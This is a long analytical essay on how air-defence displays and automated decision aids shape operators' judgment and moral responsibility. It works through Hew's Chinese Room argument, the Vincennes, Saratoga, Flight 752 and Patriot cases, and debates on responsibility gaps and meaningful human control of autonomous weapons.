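Suppose an operator has 60 tracks, each track produces one alert every six minutes, and each alert takes three seconds to read. Reading alerts would take up half of the operator's time. Showing alerts only for the ten tracks that the software ranks as most important would cut this to about 8 per cent, but the operator would miss a change in a track that the software had wrongly ranked as unimportant.

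### When more detail makes decisions worse

Extra information on a display can help with one task and not with another. *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat* compared three displays. Pilots attacked best, and understood the situation best, when the display showed both the zone where their own missiles could succeed and the zone where the enemy's could. They evaded best when it showed only the enemy's zone. A pilot trying to escape has little use for his own missiles' zone, and showing it may distract him.

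Explaining a computer's advice can have a similar effect. Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) asked people to guide a simulated military convoy using a route-planning program that was right only 66 per cent of the time. Participants who saw the program's reasons made better decisions and showed less automation bias than those who saw none. But when the program gave still more information about its reasoning, performance fell and automation bias increased again.

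Giving a reason for advice is risky because it makes the advice more persuasive even when the advice is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found this effect when an AI explained its answers in civilian tasks such as judging the tone of reviews.

An explanation is most useful when it gives the operator something to check. "Hostile because of its flight profile and lack of an IFF reply" would have shown the Patriot crew in 2003 that their own IFF query added little to what the computer had already considered. "Hostile, 94 per cent confidence" would have given them another reason to fire without anything to check.

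### What an interface can and cannot secure

These problems become harder when the machine selects and engages targets itself. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), which examines them for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists three ways to control such a weapon. People can limit the weapon itself (for example, its types of target), limit where it operates, or supervise it during use. The interface matters most for supervision.

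A good interface lets operators see what the system is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect or stop it, but it can't make them pay attention. One expert told Puscas that after a long quiet period it is hard to make sense of a sudden event "no matter how good the interface is". Designers can ask operators to search for particular objects or prompt them to check the system's status. But in her account, operators stay alert mainly when they have meaningful work to do, and an interface can't create that work if the machine does everything important.

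An interface can't replace training either. Puscas cites Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew can't tell when to intervene. Systems that keep learning make this problem worse, since an operator's understanding of them can go out of date. Some researchers want such systems to alert the operator when they need input or can't determine an answer. These alerts would help when the software can detect its own uncertainty, but not when it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer.

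Governments often call for interfaces that are "readily understandable", but Puscas warns that designers may respond by hiding a system's complexity without reducing it. Explanations only partly solve this, because they give the operator one more thing to interpret and can compromise control. She distinguishes explanations given after the event, which help crews learn how a system behaves, from information shown during an engagement, which must be brief enough to use.

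Puscas's report draws on published research and interviews with eight experts, and much of its evidence concerns cars and older automation. It is therefore stronger on what can go wrong than on how well a particular interface would work. Puscas also writes that the crew of the Vincennes failed to challenge Aegis's identification of the airliner, but the crew had made that identification themselves.

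### Five features and their costs

*Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, proposes guidelines for air-defence displays based on studies of how Navy officers judge threats. Such guidelines help a designer choose what to show, but each added feature competes for the crew's limited attention. The table lists five features that address known failures. The last column gives estimates of the attention each feature takes, because the Navy and weapons-director trials did not measure it.

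| Feature | Failure it addresses | Evidence that it helps | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude trend, as an arrow or graph | Vincennes' crew reported a climbing airliner as descending | Moderate. Navy teams with an altitude history performed better and needed less talk to clarify altitudes, but the trial did not test this feature alone | Low for an arrow, higher for a graph |
| Source and age of an IFF reply | Vincennes' crew linked a military reply to the airliner; Gettysburg's display kept old replies | Indirect. Navy teams needed less talk to clarify IFF data when the display summarised it | Moderate if shown for every track, low if shown only for a selected track or an old reply |
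| Notice of a changed track number | The airliner's number changed during the Vincennes incident, and another aircraft later received the old one | Indirect. Officers confused track numbers in the Navy's first tests, but neither trial tested a notice | Low for tracks under discussion, high if every change on the network causes an alert |
| Sensor-fault warning | Gettysburg's watch team did not know that the IFF was failing | The accident gives a strong reason to try it, but neither trial tested it | Low while equipment works, but an intermittent fault could produce so many warnings that crews ignore them |
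| Evidence against the current identity | Crews on Vincennes and Gettysburg held on to a wrong identity | Weak to moderate. Officers rated it highly but used it less than simpler panels, and Morrison and colleagues report no effect on wrongful engagements | High, because weighing evidence takes time; best for ambiguous tracks when the crew has minutes to decide |

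## Whether a display can undermine a commander's moral agency

A commander has moral agency if others can properly praise or blame them for their actions. Patrick Hew argues that a command and control system, meaning the command centre with its displays and other equipment, can undermine moral agency in two ways. It can cause commanders to handle symbols without regard to their meaning, or it can leave them unable to find out whether the symbols are true. If he is right, a commander who orders an attack on the wrong target may sometimes not be the person to blame.

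### The commander in the Chinese Room

Hew builds on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle was arguing against the view that a computer running the right program would have a mind in the same sense that people do. In Hew's version, a man called John sits in a closed room, and cards with Chinese symbols arrive through a slot. John can't read Chinese, so he uses an English rulebook to choose which cards to send out in reply. His replies are always right, but he doesn't understand any of them. Since John does what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

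Hew puts a commander in John's place. Tactical symbols replace the Chinese cards, and a control panel replaces the output slot. He gives "If ⌂ moves inside the circle, then set flag to true" as an example of a rule. A person could follow it without knowing whether the mark stands for an airliner or what the flag sets in motion. Hew calls this syntactic processing, because it depends only on the symbols and how they are arranged. His argument then runs as follows:

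1. John, working from the rulebook, lacks a mind. (Hew accepts this from Searle without defending it.)
2. A commander who handles symbols purely by rule is in John's position, whether the rules are in a book, in memory or in habit.
3. That commander therefore lacks a mind too.
4. Moral agency requires at least a mind.
5. That commander is therefore not a moral agent.
6. A system that causes a commander to work this way undermines the commander's moral agency.

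Hew supports the fourth step by arguing that if John counts as a moral agent, mousetraps and thermostats must count too, because they turn inputs into outputs just as mindlessly.

The first step is too strong. John has a mind. He reads English, and he could get bored or refuse to go on. He just doesn't understand the cards, so others can't fairly blame him for what is written on them. If someone tells him that a certain card is an order for an execution, he becomes responsible for sending it, even though he still can't read it. Hew's argument works better if it concerns only John's responsibility for a particular act, not his general standing as a moral agent.

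The weaker form also avoids most of the dispute about Searle. The best-known reply to him is that John is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and cards might understand Chinese. Searle answered that John could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. The two sides disagree about whether anything in the room understands Chinese, but both can accept that John doesn't, which is all Hew needs. A crew and its equipment might between them hold all the facts about an approaching aircraft, as the Gettysburg strike group nearly did, and the captain could still lack them.

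### Compulsion and ignorance

Hew's first condition for moral agency is that a commander processes information at the level of meaning. He compares this condition with Aristotle's account of compulsion in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle held that people receive praise and blame for voluntary acts, and that compulsion or ignorance can make an act involuntary. An act is compulsory when its "moving principle" lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone away. Hew treats the rulebook as John's moving principle because it explains every card John sends and John had no part in writing it.

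The comparison is strained because the wind moves a person's body, whereas John moves his own hands and could stop. Aristotle considers throwing cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm closer to a voluntary act, because the people doing it move their own limbs and could refrain. Commanders may also have helped write their rulebook. A captain who sets the conditions under which Aegis fires automatically has contributed a good deal to what happens later.

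The second condition is that a commander who works from symbols must be able to check that they are true. Hew doesn't claim to deduce this from the Chinese Room, since this commander understands the display and only lacks a way to check it. The commander must be able to confirm that the sensor is working and that the crew is using it in a way that trials or simulations have shown to give correct results. The condition also requires commanders to be able to tell what their orders will cause. In 2003, for example, the Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that this would fire a missile.

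Hew draws on Aristotle, who noted that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they are responsible for, and even double the penalty for drunk offenders, who could have stayed sober. Lawmakers also punish ignorance that comes from carelessness. Hew infers that commanders who could check their sensors but don't are choosing to be ignorant, and remain accountable. A commander loses moral agency only when the system provides no way to check.

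Aristotle's examples of excusable ignorance resemble the accidents in air defence. They include a parent who mistakes a son for an enemy, and a man who fires a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Aristotle thought such people might deserve pardon, but he did not suggest that they had stopped being people whom others can praise and blame.

Philosophers now often separate excuses from exemptions. An excuse, such as a reasonable mistake, removes or reduces blame for one act. An exemption applies to someone, such as a small child, whom it makes no sense to blame in the usual way. Hew's second condition describes an excuse, but his talk of lost moral agency makes it sound like an exemption. An officer who relies on a false display and has no way to check it has a good excuse, but is still a moral agent and remains responsible for later decisions.

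### Down conversion and up conversion

Hew first expected the Vincennes case to show that the design of the combat information centre had made the captain and his team process information syntactically, following symbols without attending to their meaning. He gave up this claim partly because it is hard to establish. People who process information this way may behave identically to people who attend to meaning, so telling them apart would amount to solving the philosophical problem of other minds.

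Hew turned instead to the exchanges between people and machines. To pass information on, someone reduces what they mean to a word, number or symbol. Hew calls this down conversion, and he calls the receiver's recovery of the meaning up conversion. Aboard Vincennes, the captain asked what track 4474 was doing, probably meaning "the aircraft coming towards us". At least one crew member apparently typed in the number, which had earlier been the airliner's but by then belonged to a different aircraft. The ship's IFF display similarly showed a reply, probably from another aircraft, beside the airliner's symbol.

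This narrower claim has better evidence, but it supports less of the original argument. The captain asked a meaningful question, and the syntactic steps happened in a crew member's typing and in a machine that had no moral agency to lose. The Vincennes case therefore shows how a false picture can form, but it doesn't show a commander who had become like John. The IFF example fits the second condition better, because what matters there is whether the crew could have checked which aircraft had replied.

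### USS Saratoga: an exercise order carried out as real

A missile firing aboard the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga in 1992 is a better test of the first condition, because investigators established how the people involved understood a crucial phrase. During a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, an officer in the carrier's combat direction centre, a room much like a CIC, started a simulated missile attack at short notice on three allied ships playing the enemy. According to the Naval Safety Command, whose account draws on the Navy's Court of Inquiry, he did not make sure all participants knew it was a simulation.

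Supervisors woke the missile operators late in the evening and told them to hurry. One operator took a console in the centre with the tactical action officer. The other two worked in a control room at the missile launcher, on a circuit that connected them only to the first operator. At 11:53 p.m. the first operator asked for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. All three operators had learned that crews used this phrase only when they expected to fire. The request went through a weapons coordinator to the tactical action officer, who approved it, but neither officer understood the phrase.

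An operator in the launcher's control room asked, "Is this the real thing?" The operator in the centre said it was, without asking either officer. Just after midnight, two missiles hit the Turkish ship Muavenet, killing five people, including its commanding officer. When the officers in the centre heard of the launch, the response was that it was "all an exercise".

The two officers come closest to John. They received a phrase and gave the reply that moved the sequence forward, without knowing what that reply would do. But they knew this was an exercise, which the operators did not, so they were hardly mindless. They were ignorant of only one phrase, but they needed to know it to supervise the launch.

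The operators, by contrast, gave every order the meaning they had learned in training. They were working at the level of meaning but still fired at an ally, because their up conversion produced a meaning the officers had never intended. Meeting the first condition can prevent one kind of error, but it can't ensure that the recovered meaning is correct.

The operator who pressed the fire button knew that he was firing missiles at a ship, so he differs from Aristotle's person in the wind, even though the Court of Inquiry described him as "the 'trigger' directed by others and little else". His defence is that he reasonably believed the ship was hostile and had no independent way to check, which is an excuse under Hew's second condition. The operator in the centre has a weaker excuse, because he could have asked the officers in the same room during the roughly 15 minutes of the firing sequence.

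The court recommended standard phrases, checklists and repeating orders back. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) distinguishes following rules from exercising command judgment and warns against reducing ethical conduct to technical compliance. Hew's first condition makes a similar distinction. The Saratoga case complicates this distinction. Stricter rule-following would probably have saved lives there, because a standard phrase helps people share a meaning if they have all learned the same one. But an officer who hears "arm and tune" repeated word for word learns only that the operator heard the words. If the operator had replied, "Arming live missiles for a real engagement", the officer would have known that something was wrong.

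### Flight 752: a display turned the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which had just taken off, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran had attacked an American base in Iraq a few hours earlier and was on alert for retaliation. According to the *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020) from Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north, so its display showed everything in the wrong direction.

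| | True value | Value on the display |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the unit to the aircraft | 143° (south-east) | 250° (west-south-west) |
| Aircraft's course | 309° (north-west) | 52° (north-east) |

An airliner leaving Tehran's international airport thus seemed to approach the capital from roughly the direction of Iraq. A simple misalignment should rotate the direction to the aircraft and its course by the same angle. The direction differs by 107 degrees and the course by 103, but rounding or measurements at slightly different moments could explain the gap. Iran gave the error as 107 degrees in 2020 and 105 in its final report. The figures fit the misalignment explanation reasonably well, but they all come from Iran.

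Iran also staged a re-enactment, which AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) describes in extracts from the final report. Two air-defence units stood at the original site, one misaligned and one correctly aligned, while a Boeing 737 twice flew a similar route. Both times, operators of the misaligned unit saw the aircraft coming from the west, and operators of the other unit saw it coming from the airport. This shows that such a misalignment would have produced the false picture, but not that the original unit was misaligned on the morning of the attack.

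Canada, which had many citizens and residents aboard, sent the evidence it could obtain to a forensic team. The team's report, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, treats the misalignment as possible but finds Iran's explanation of it incomplete. Iran said that moving the unit 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. caused the error. But according to the report, the vehicle probably drove that short distance under its own power, and crews don't normally have to recalibrate the direction system after such a move. The team also doubted Iran's claim that the unit had stayed on standby until 6:07, minutes before the airliner took off, even though Iran's air defences were supposed to be on high alert.

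The standby claim affects how much blame the operator deserves. FlightGlobal (2021) reports that four other airliners left the same airport between the unit's move and flight 752's departure. If the unit's radar was on, those flights should also have appeared in the wrong place, which would have given the operator and his superiors several chances to notice the error. If the radar was off until 6:07, as standby normally implies, flight 752 was the first departure from that airport the operator could have seen after the move. The Canadian team thought the military should have detected such a large error in either case.

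The misalignment also changed only the directions on the display, leaving an aircraft's distance, height and speed as they were. According to the Canadian report, an operator who properly uses a unit of this type in good condition should be able to tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. Some versions of the unit can also query transponders, and flight 752's was working normally, according to Iran's own report. The evidence therefore supports misalignment as a plausible first step, but not as a sufficient explanation for the launch.

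Hew's second condition does not clearly establish that the operator had lost his moral agency. Iran says that the crew failed to follow an alignment procedure, so they apparently could have corrected the display. By Hew's reasoning, the operator therefore chose to be ignorant, but "chose" is too strong for someone who didn't suspect an error. Aristotle's "carelessness" may fit better, but that depends on the disputed standby claim and on how well the military had trained him, which Iran did not disclose.

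The operator knew that nobody had confirmed the target. He tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired 20 seconds later, 45 seconds after first detecting the aircraft, although Iranian procedure forbade firing without contact with the centre. A person who knows that a picture is unconfirmed can still decide whether to act on it, and can properly be blamed for deciding badly. A missing check is a better excuse when the person doesn't know it is missing, as with the Gettysburg watch team and its failing IFF.

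### Skill, degrees and trusted instruments

Hew says his conclusion about rule-following holds "even more strongly" for commanders who follow rules out of habit. But if habit removed moral agency, the most practised officers would have the least, because skilled people rely on habit all the time. Aegis officers in real incidents, for example, mostly judged a situation by recognising a familiar pattern.

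Unlike John, a skilled person can respond differently when a case stops fitting the rule. An experienced driver stops at a red light without thinking, but drives through it if a police officer waves her on. John can't make such an exception because he doesn't know what the cards are for. Hew comes close to this distinction when he discusses story generation, in which an officer rejects the idea that an aircraft is hostile because no plausible story explains why a hostile aircraft would be there. His worry is therefore more convincing for crews trained only through rote drills than for crews who act quickly because they are experienced.

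Moral agency, or at least responsibility for a particular act, may also come in degrees. Hew's conditions are either met or not, yet the officers on Saratoga understood the situation but misunderstood a phrase. Hew suggests that people may process information syntactically only for short periods and without intending to. It would be odd to say that a sailor stops being a moral agent for the second it takes to type a track number. It makes more sense for blame to depend on how much a person understood and could have found out. This standard is less clear-cut than Hew's conditions, but investigators already have to make such judgments.

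A different problem with the second condition is that almost everyone relies on instruments they can't personally verify. A pilot in cloud trusts an altimeter, and a doctor trusts a laboratory result. If moral agency required personal proof, few professionals would have it. Hew requires less, since a commander may rely on earlier trials and on signs that the equipment is working. But that reliance is only as good as the information that reaches the crew, as the experience of Patriot crews in 2003 showed. Fault indicators can also fail, so at some point a commander has to rely on something unchecked.

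Hew limits this condition to people who work from symbols. Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued in 2010 that it is unreasonable to hold "cubicle warriors" responsible for what they do through remote-controlled military robots, because these operators are detached from reality and see too clean a picture of it. Hew accepts this only for operators who see nothing but symbols stripped of their meaning. Many drone operators watch video, which he classes as an extension of human sight. Video lets people interpret a scene for themselves, but they can misinterpret it, as the drone crews in the Kabul strike of 2021 did when they misjudged the driver.

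Ignorance at the moment of firing can also result from an earlier failure. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following blame back to such a failure. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still to blame for having driven drunk. Similarly, a captain who sails with a known sensor fault may deserve blame for being unable to check a track weeks later. Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen the danger. It may therefore apply to crew members who had watched an IFF system fail, but not to someone who joined the watch that evening and had heard nothing about the failure.

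### Grounds to deny agency, but none to affirm it

Hew's two conditions are necessary for moral agency, but he doesn't claim that they are sufficient, so meeting both doesn't prove that a commander has agency. He calls the lack of sufficient conditions a gap in normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act, and says that filling it appears much harder. He also can't show that any particular redesign would restore a commander's agency.

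In ordinary life, people presume that an adult is a moral agent unless something defeats the presumption, so a list of things that defeat it is most of what they need to judge someone. Approving equipment requires more than such a list, because a system may avoid Hew's two faults and have others that keep a display from supporting moral agency. Hew therefore recommends that ethicists keep a "Moral View" of each system, tracking the design choices that could affect someone's moral agency, much as ergonomists already track effects on users.

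An inspector could check the second condition before a ship sails or a battery deploys by asking whether the watch can see that the IFF is working, which aircraft it is querying and when someone last aligned the radar. The first condition is harder to check, but not as hard as Hew's remark about other minds suggests. The Saratoga investigators established that two officers did not understand "arm and tune". A trainer could discover such a misunderstanding in advance by stopping an exercise just after an officer gives an order and asking that officer what the crew will do next.

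## Who is responsible when display and judgment both fail

A commander who remains a moral agent can still have a good excuse for a wrongful engagement. Others may then have to answer for the deaths, such as those who designed or tested the display, trained the crew, or chose how to use the weapon.

### Responsibility, blame and the law

Anything that contributes to an outcome is causally responsible for it, as the Tornado's failed transponder was for the shootdown. Only people can be morally responsible, because only they can act for moral reasons. Legal responsibility depends on what the relevant law forbids and what must be proved in court.

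Blaming people means judging that they did wrong, while holding them accountable means making them explain their actions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. An officer who deserves no blame can still be called to give a full account, and one who is guilty may never have to explain anything.

Criminal law makes it hard to convict someone for a mistake about a target. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. A captain who believes that an airliner is a fighter lacks that intent, even if the belief is careless. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, but not negligence.

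Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if he or she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but a subordinate must still have committed a crime. If a sailor reports a wrong altitude in good faith, there is no crime for the captain to have prevented. The weapon can't have committed the crime either, because, as the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out, machines have no intentions.

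Armed forces can act on lesser faults. American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty, and a service can reprimand officers or remove them from command without a trial. These national rules matter most for friendly fire, because the war crime of attacking civilians does not cover an attack on a country's own aircrew.

### The interface as a moral buffer

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Part of her evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. She reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim and 35 per cent when the victim was in another room,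 but the 70 per cent figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When they only shared a room with the victim, 60 per cent refused to continue to the strongest shock, so the effect of distance is still large.

Cummings also argues that people treat computers as agents that can take the blame. In one study, computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. A doctor who follows it could say that the computer made the decision to end life support. She also criticises a military planning tool for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which she says adds to planners' detachment from the deaths they are planning.

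None of these studies tested whether officers with more automated displays feel less responsible or fire more readily. The argument about detachment also fits a planned missile strike better than air defence. The crew of the Vincennes were far from the airliner's passengers but thought they were about to be attacked, so detachment is a poor explanation of why they fired.

A moral buffer may make people feel less responsible without reducing their actual responsibility. The doctor who blames APACHE has still ended the treatment. Cummings's argument is therefore more useful as a warning to designers than as a defence for users. She cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. She also suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people make less effort in groups. That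 is risky in a combat information centre, where colleagues are often the only check on a mistaken officer. The Navy criticised Gettysburg's crew for giving the captain too little backup.

### Operators who see only a screen

Royakkers and van Est go further than Cummings, concluding that remote operators cannot reasonably be held responsible for their decisions. They start from the common view that people are responsible only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. They argue that operators working from a screen come to see the enemy as less than human and so no longer fully grasp what they are doing. They expect operators' understanding to get worse if designers replace video with abstract images to spare them stress, if software starts to advise on the ethics of an attack, and if operators have less time to decide.

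An operator who feels little about a death can still know that it will happen. If numbness were an excuse, the most callous people would be the least responsible. Royakkers and van Est report that drone operators suffer stress from what they see on screen and from going home to their families after a shift of killing. These operators evidently understand that the war is real.

Their point about speed is stronger. An operator lacks facts, whatever they feel about the enemy, if they have seconds to respond to a processed picture and can't tell what went into it. This comes close to Hew's condition that commanders must be able to check their symbols, and it partly excuses the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. It can't excuse everyone who works from a screen, because the time and the available checks vary between engagements.

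### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict what a system that learns will do.
- The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not control its choice of target.
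- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.

Sparrow also holds that a war can be just only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to a type of weapon that typically does so and concludes that using it would be unethical.

Sparrow did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of his time, which he compared to long-range artillery. The Patriot of 2003 belongs with those weapons because it followed rules that people had written. But Sparrow saw a version of the problem in fighter aircraft where artificial intelligence interprets sensor data and shows the pilot icons for each object's identity and threat. If an icon is wrong, it remains unclear who is responsible for the identification, even if the pilot approved the shot.

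In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, the philosophers Champagne and Tonkens reply that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Somebody would then have to answer for a wrongful attack, and the arrangement might make senior people more careful. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, and punishing the volunteer for something they could not control would repeat the unfairness that Sparrow objects to.

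Miller replies more convincingly that leaders who deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable are morally responsible if it causes unjust deaths. Sparrow had anticipated this argument and thought it peculiar to treat a "smart" weapon like a shell that may land off target. The comparison is less peculiar if testers have measured how often the weapon errs. A commander who deploys a system that misidentifies one aircraft in a thousand has chosen to take that risk and can be asked to justify it, even without choosing which aircraft the system will hit. A responsibility gap is more plausible for a system that keeps learning after its tests, because the measured error rate may no longer apply.

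*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* claims more broadly that any accountability gap created by AI comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. This claim fits the Patriot case well, since tests had revealed the system's misclassifications before the war. It is less convincing for an error that no reasonable amount of testing would have found.

### The moral crumple zone

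Unlike Sparrow, who fears that there will be nobody to blame, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, fears that people will blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the trouble. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it "primarily on human error". A presidential commission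 later criticised the wider system, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

The operators did make serious mistakes, so applying Elish's concept requires a way to judge how much of the blame they deserved. Without one, every punished operator can look like a victim of the system. A reasonable test compares the blame with the time, information and authority the person had. Some jobs fail this test from the start. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* warns that people told to monitor a weapon until impact may be given a task in which human error is likely. If an army assigns such a task mainly to have a human formally in charge, it has decided in advance who will be blamed.

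### Shared responsibility

Miller describes a case in which a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Because they are working together towards a shared end, Miller holds each of them responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for killing the man.

Institutional responsibility, which comes with a person's job, may be distributed differently from moral responsibility. A military's rules might hold the commander alone responsible for the killing, even if the whole crew shares moral responsibility for it. Miller sees this as an opportunity, because institutions can close a responsibility gap by attaching duties to particular jobs before anything goes wrong.

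Commanders would bear the largest share of the responsibility in the field, and could face heavier punishment than their subordinates. Analysts would have to judge independently and avoid relying too much on the machine. If an override exists but nobody has time to use it sensibly, Miller holds the commanders who decided to deploy the weapon responsible. He also holds designers and manufacturers partly responsible for bad outcomes if they knew the weapon was unpredictable. The table applies this reasoning to the accidents and extends it to testers and trainers.

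| Role | What the person would answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Designer or manufacturer | Dangers they knew of or should have foreseen | The large screens on Vincennes could not show altitude in real time |
| Tester | Whether they looked for likely faults and reported those they found | Tests revealed Patriot's misclassifications, but crews' training did not cover them |
| Trainer | Whether crews learned to question the equipment | Patriot crews learned through rote drills to trust the system |
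| Commander | The choice of crew, operating mode and target | Patriot units used automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft |

Miller's idea of joint action fits a drone crew better than it fits designers. An engineer who wrote Patriot's classification rules years before the war did not share the crew's aim of destroying a particular track. If that engineer deserves blame, it is for ignoring a danger at the time, which is ordinary negligence and can be judged without a theory of collective responsibility. Miller would also allow punishment of people who only failed to stop or report others. That might encourage sailors to report a failing IFF system, but it could also encourage those who had kept quiet to hide the failure from investigators.

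### What happened to the people involved

The reviews of the Vincennes shootdown examined individual conduct in unusual detail. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes separate opinions from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General George Crist, head of Central Command. Crowe found no "culpable conduct" aboard and placed the principal responsibility on Iran, which he said had started a sea battle with American ships and then let an airliner fly into it. Crist also defended the decision of the captain, Will Rogers, but criticised the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. That officer did not check the console in front of him before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending.

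The display did not give the rate of change in altitude, as Cummings notes, so the check was harder than Crist suggested when he wrote that the console "would have immediately shown increasing not decreasing altitude". Even so, the airliner was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired, and the sailor reporting the descent thought it had earlier reached 11,000, so one look at the altitude should have raised doubts. The officer deserves some blame for not looking, but not much, because the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire.

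Crowe and Crist also disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the decision. Crowe said Aegis had "performed as designed" but asked for improvements to its displays. Equipment can meet its specification and still mislead a crew if the specification is poor. In their released opinions, neither man asked who had approved the specification for Aegis.

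Rogers remained in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

| Case | Known consequences for individuals |
|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard; the captain later received a decoration |
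| Saratoga, 1992 | The Navy disciplined the captain and several others without courts-martial |
| Patriot, 2003 | Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired within the rules; it is unclear whether the Army punished anyone for either shootdown |
| Flight 752, 2020 | In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the air-defence unit's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms |
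| Gettysburg, 2024 | The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and has not disclosed any other measures |

These outcomes only partly support Elish's argument. Crowe excused the people nearest to the Vincennes shootdown, and Central Command excused the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The Flight 752 case fits better, and victims' relatives rejected the trial because it spared senior officials. But the operator had fired without making the required contact with his superiors, so he deserved some blame whatever they had done.

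Justin Hodges's removal as Gettysburg's captain is harder to judge because some of the failures behind his decision were outside his control. Air Force Times reports that the Navy declined to specify its other accountability actions and redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The aircrew's accounts had already appeared on social media, and investigators said the crew were upset because nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or answering for it. The Navy may have disciplined others privately, but the people it nearly killed can't learn from secret discipline whether anyone has answered for the mistake.

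No designer or supplier is publicly known to have faced a penalty in any of these cases. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the American government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law bars claims against the government over wartime combat, and the court reasoned that suits against the builders would impose a duty of care that the law was meant to exclude. The case ended without a trial on whether the companies had designed Aegis badly.

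## What makes human control of a weapon meaningful

Courts and navies decide who was responsible for a wrongful engagement after it happens. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates them, want responsibility settled before an attack. They ask for "meaningful human control" over every attack, so that someone always understands what the weapon will do and can answer for it. The phrase caught on partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it meant.

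### Why pressing a button is not enough

Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. He called for a definition of such control "over individual attacks". In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood credits Moyes with coining the phrase, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), point to an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare.

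*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper Heather Roff wrote with Moyes, starts from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Its second premise is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates that they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't in control in any substantive sense.

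Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. There is a human in the loop for every shot, but the person knows nothing about the targets and doesn't even know what the button does. This is much the same position as that of Hew's commander in the Chinese Room.

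A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, like the person in the light-bulb case, depends entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control because he combines the information they provide with what he knows about the weapon and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. Distance from the target is therefore not what makes the light-bulb case so bad.

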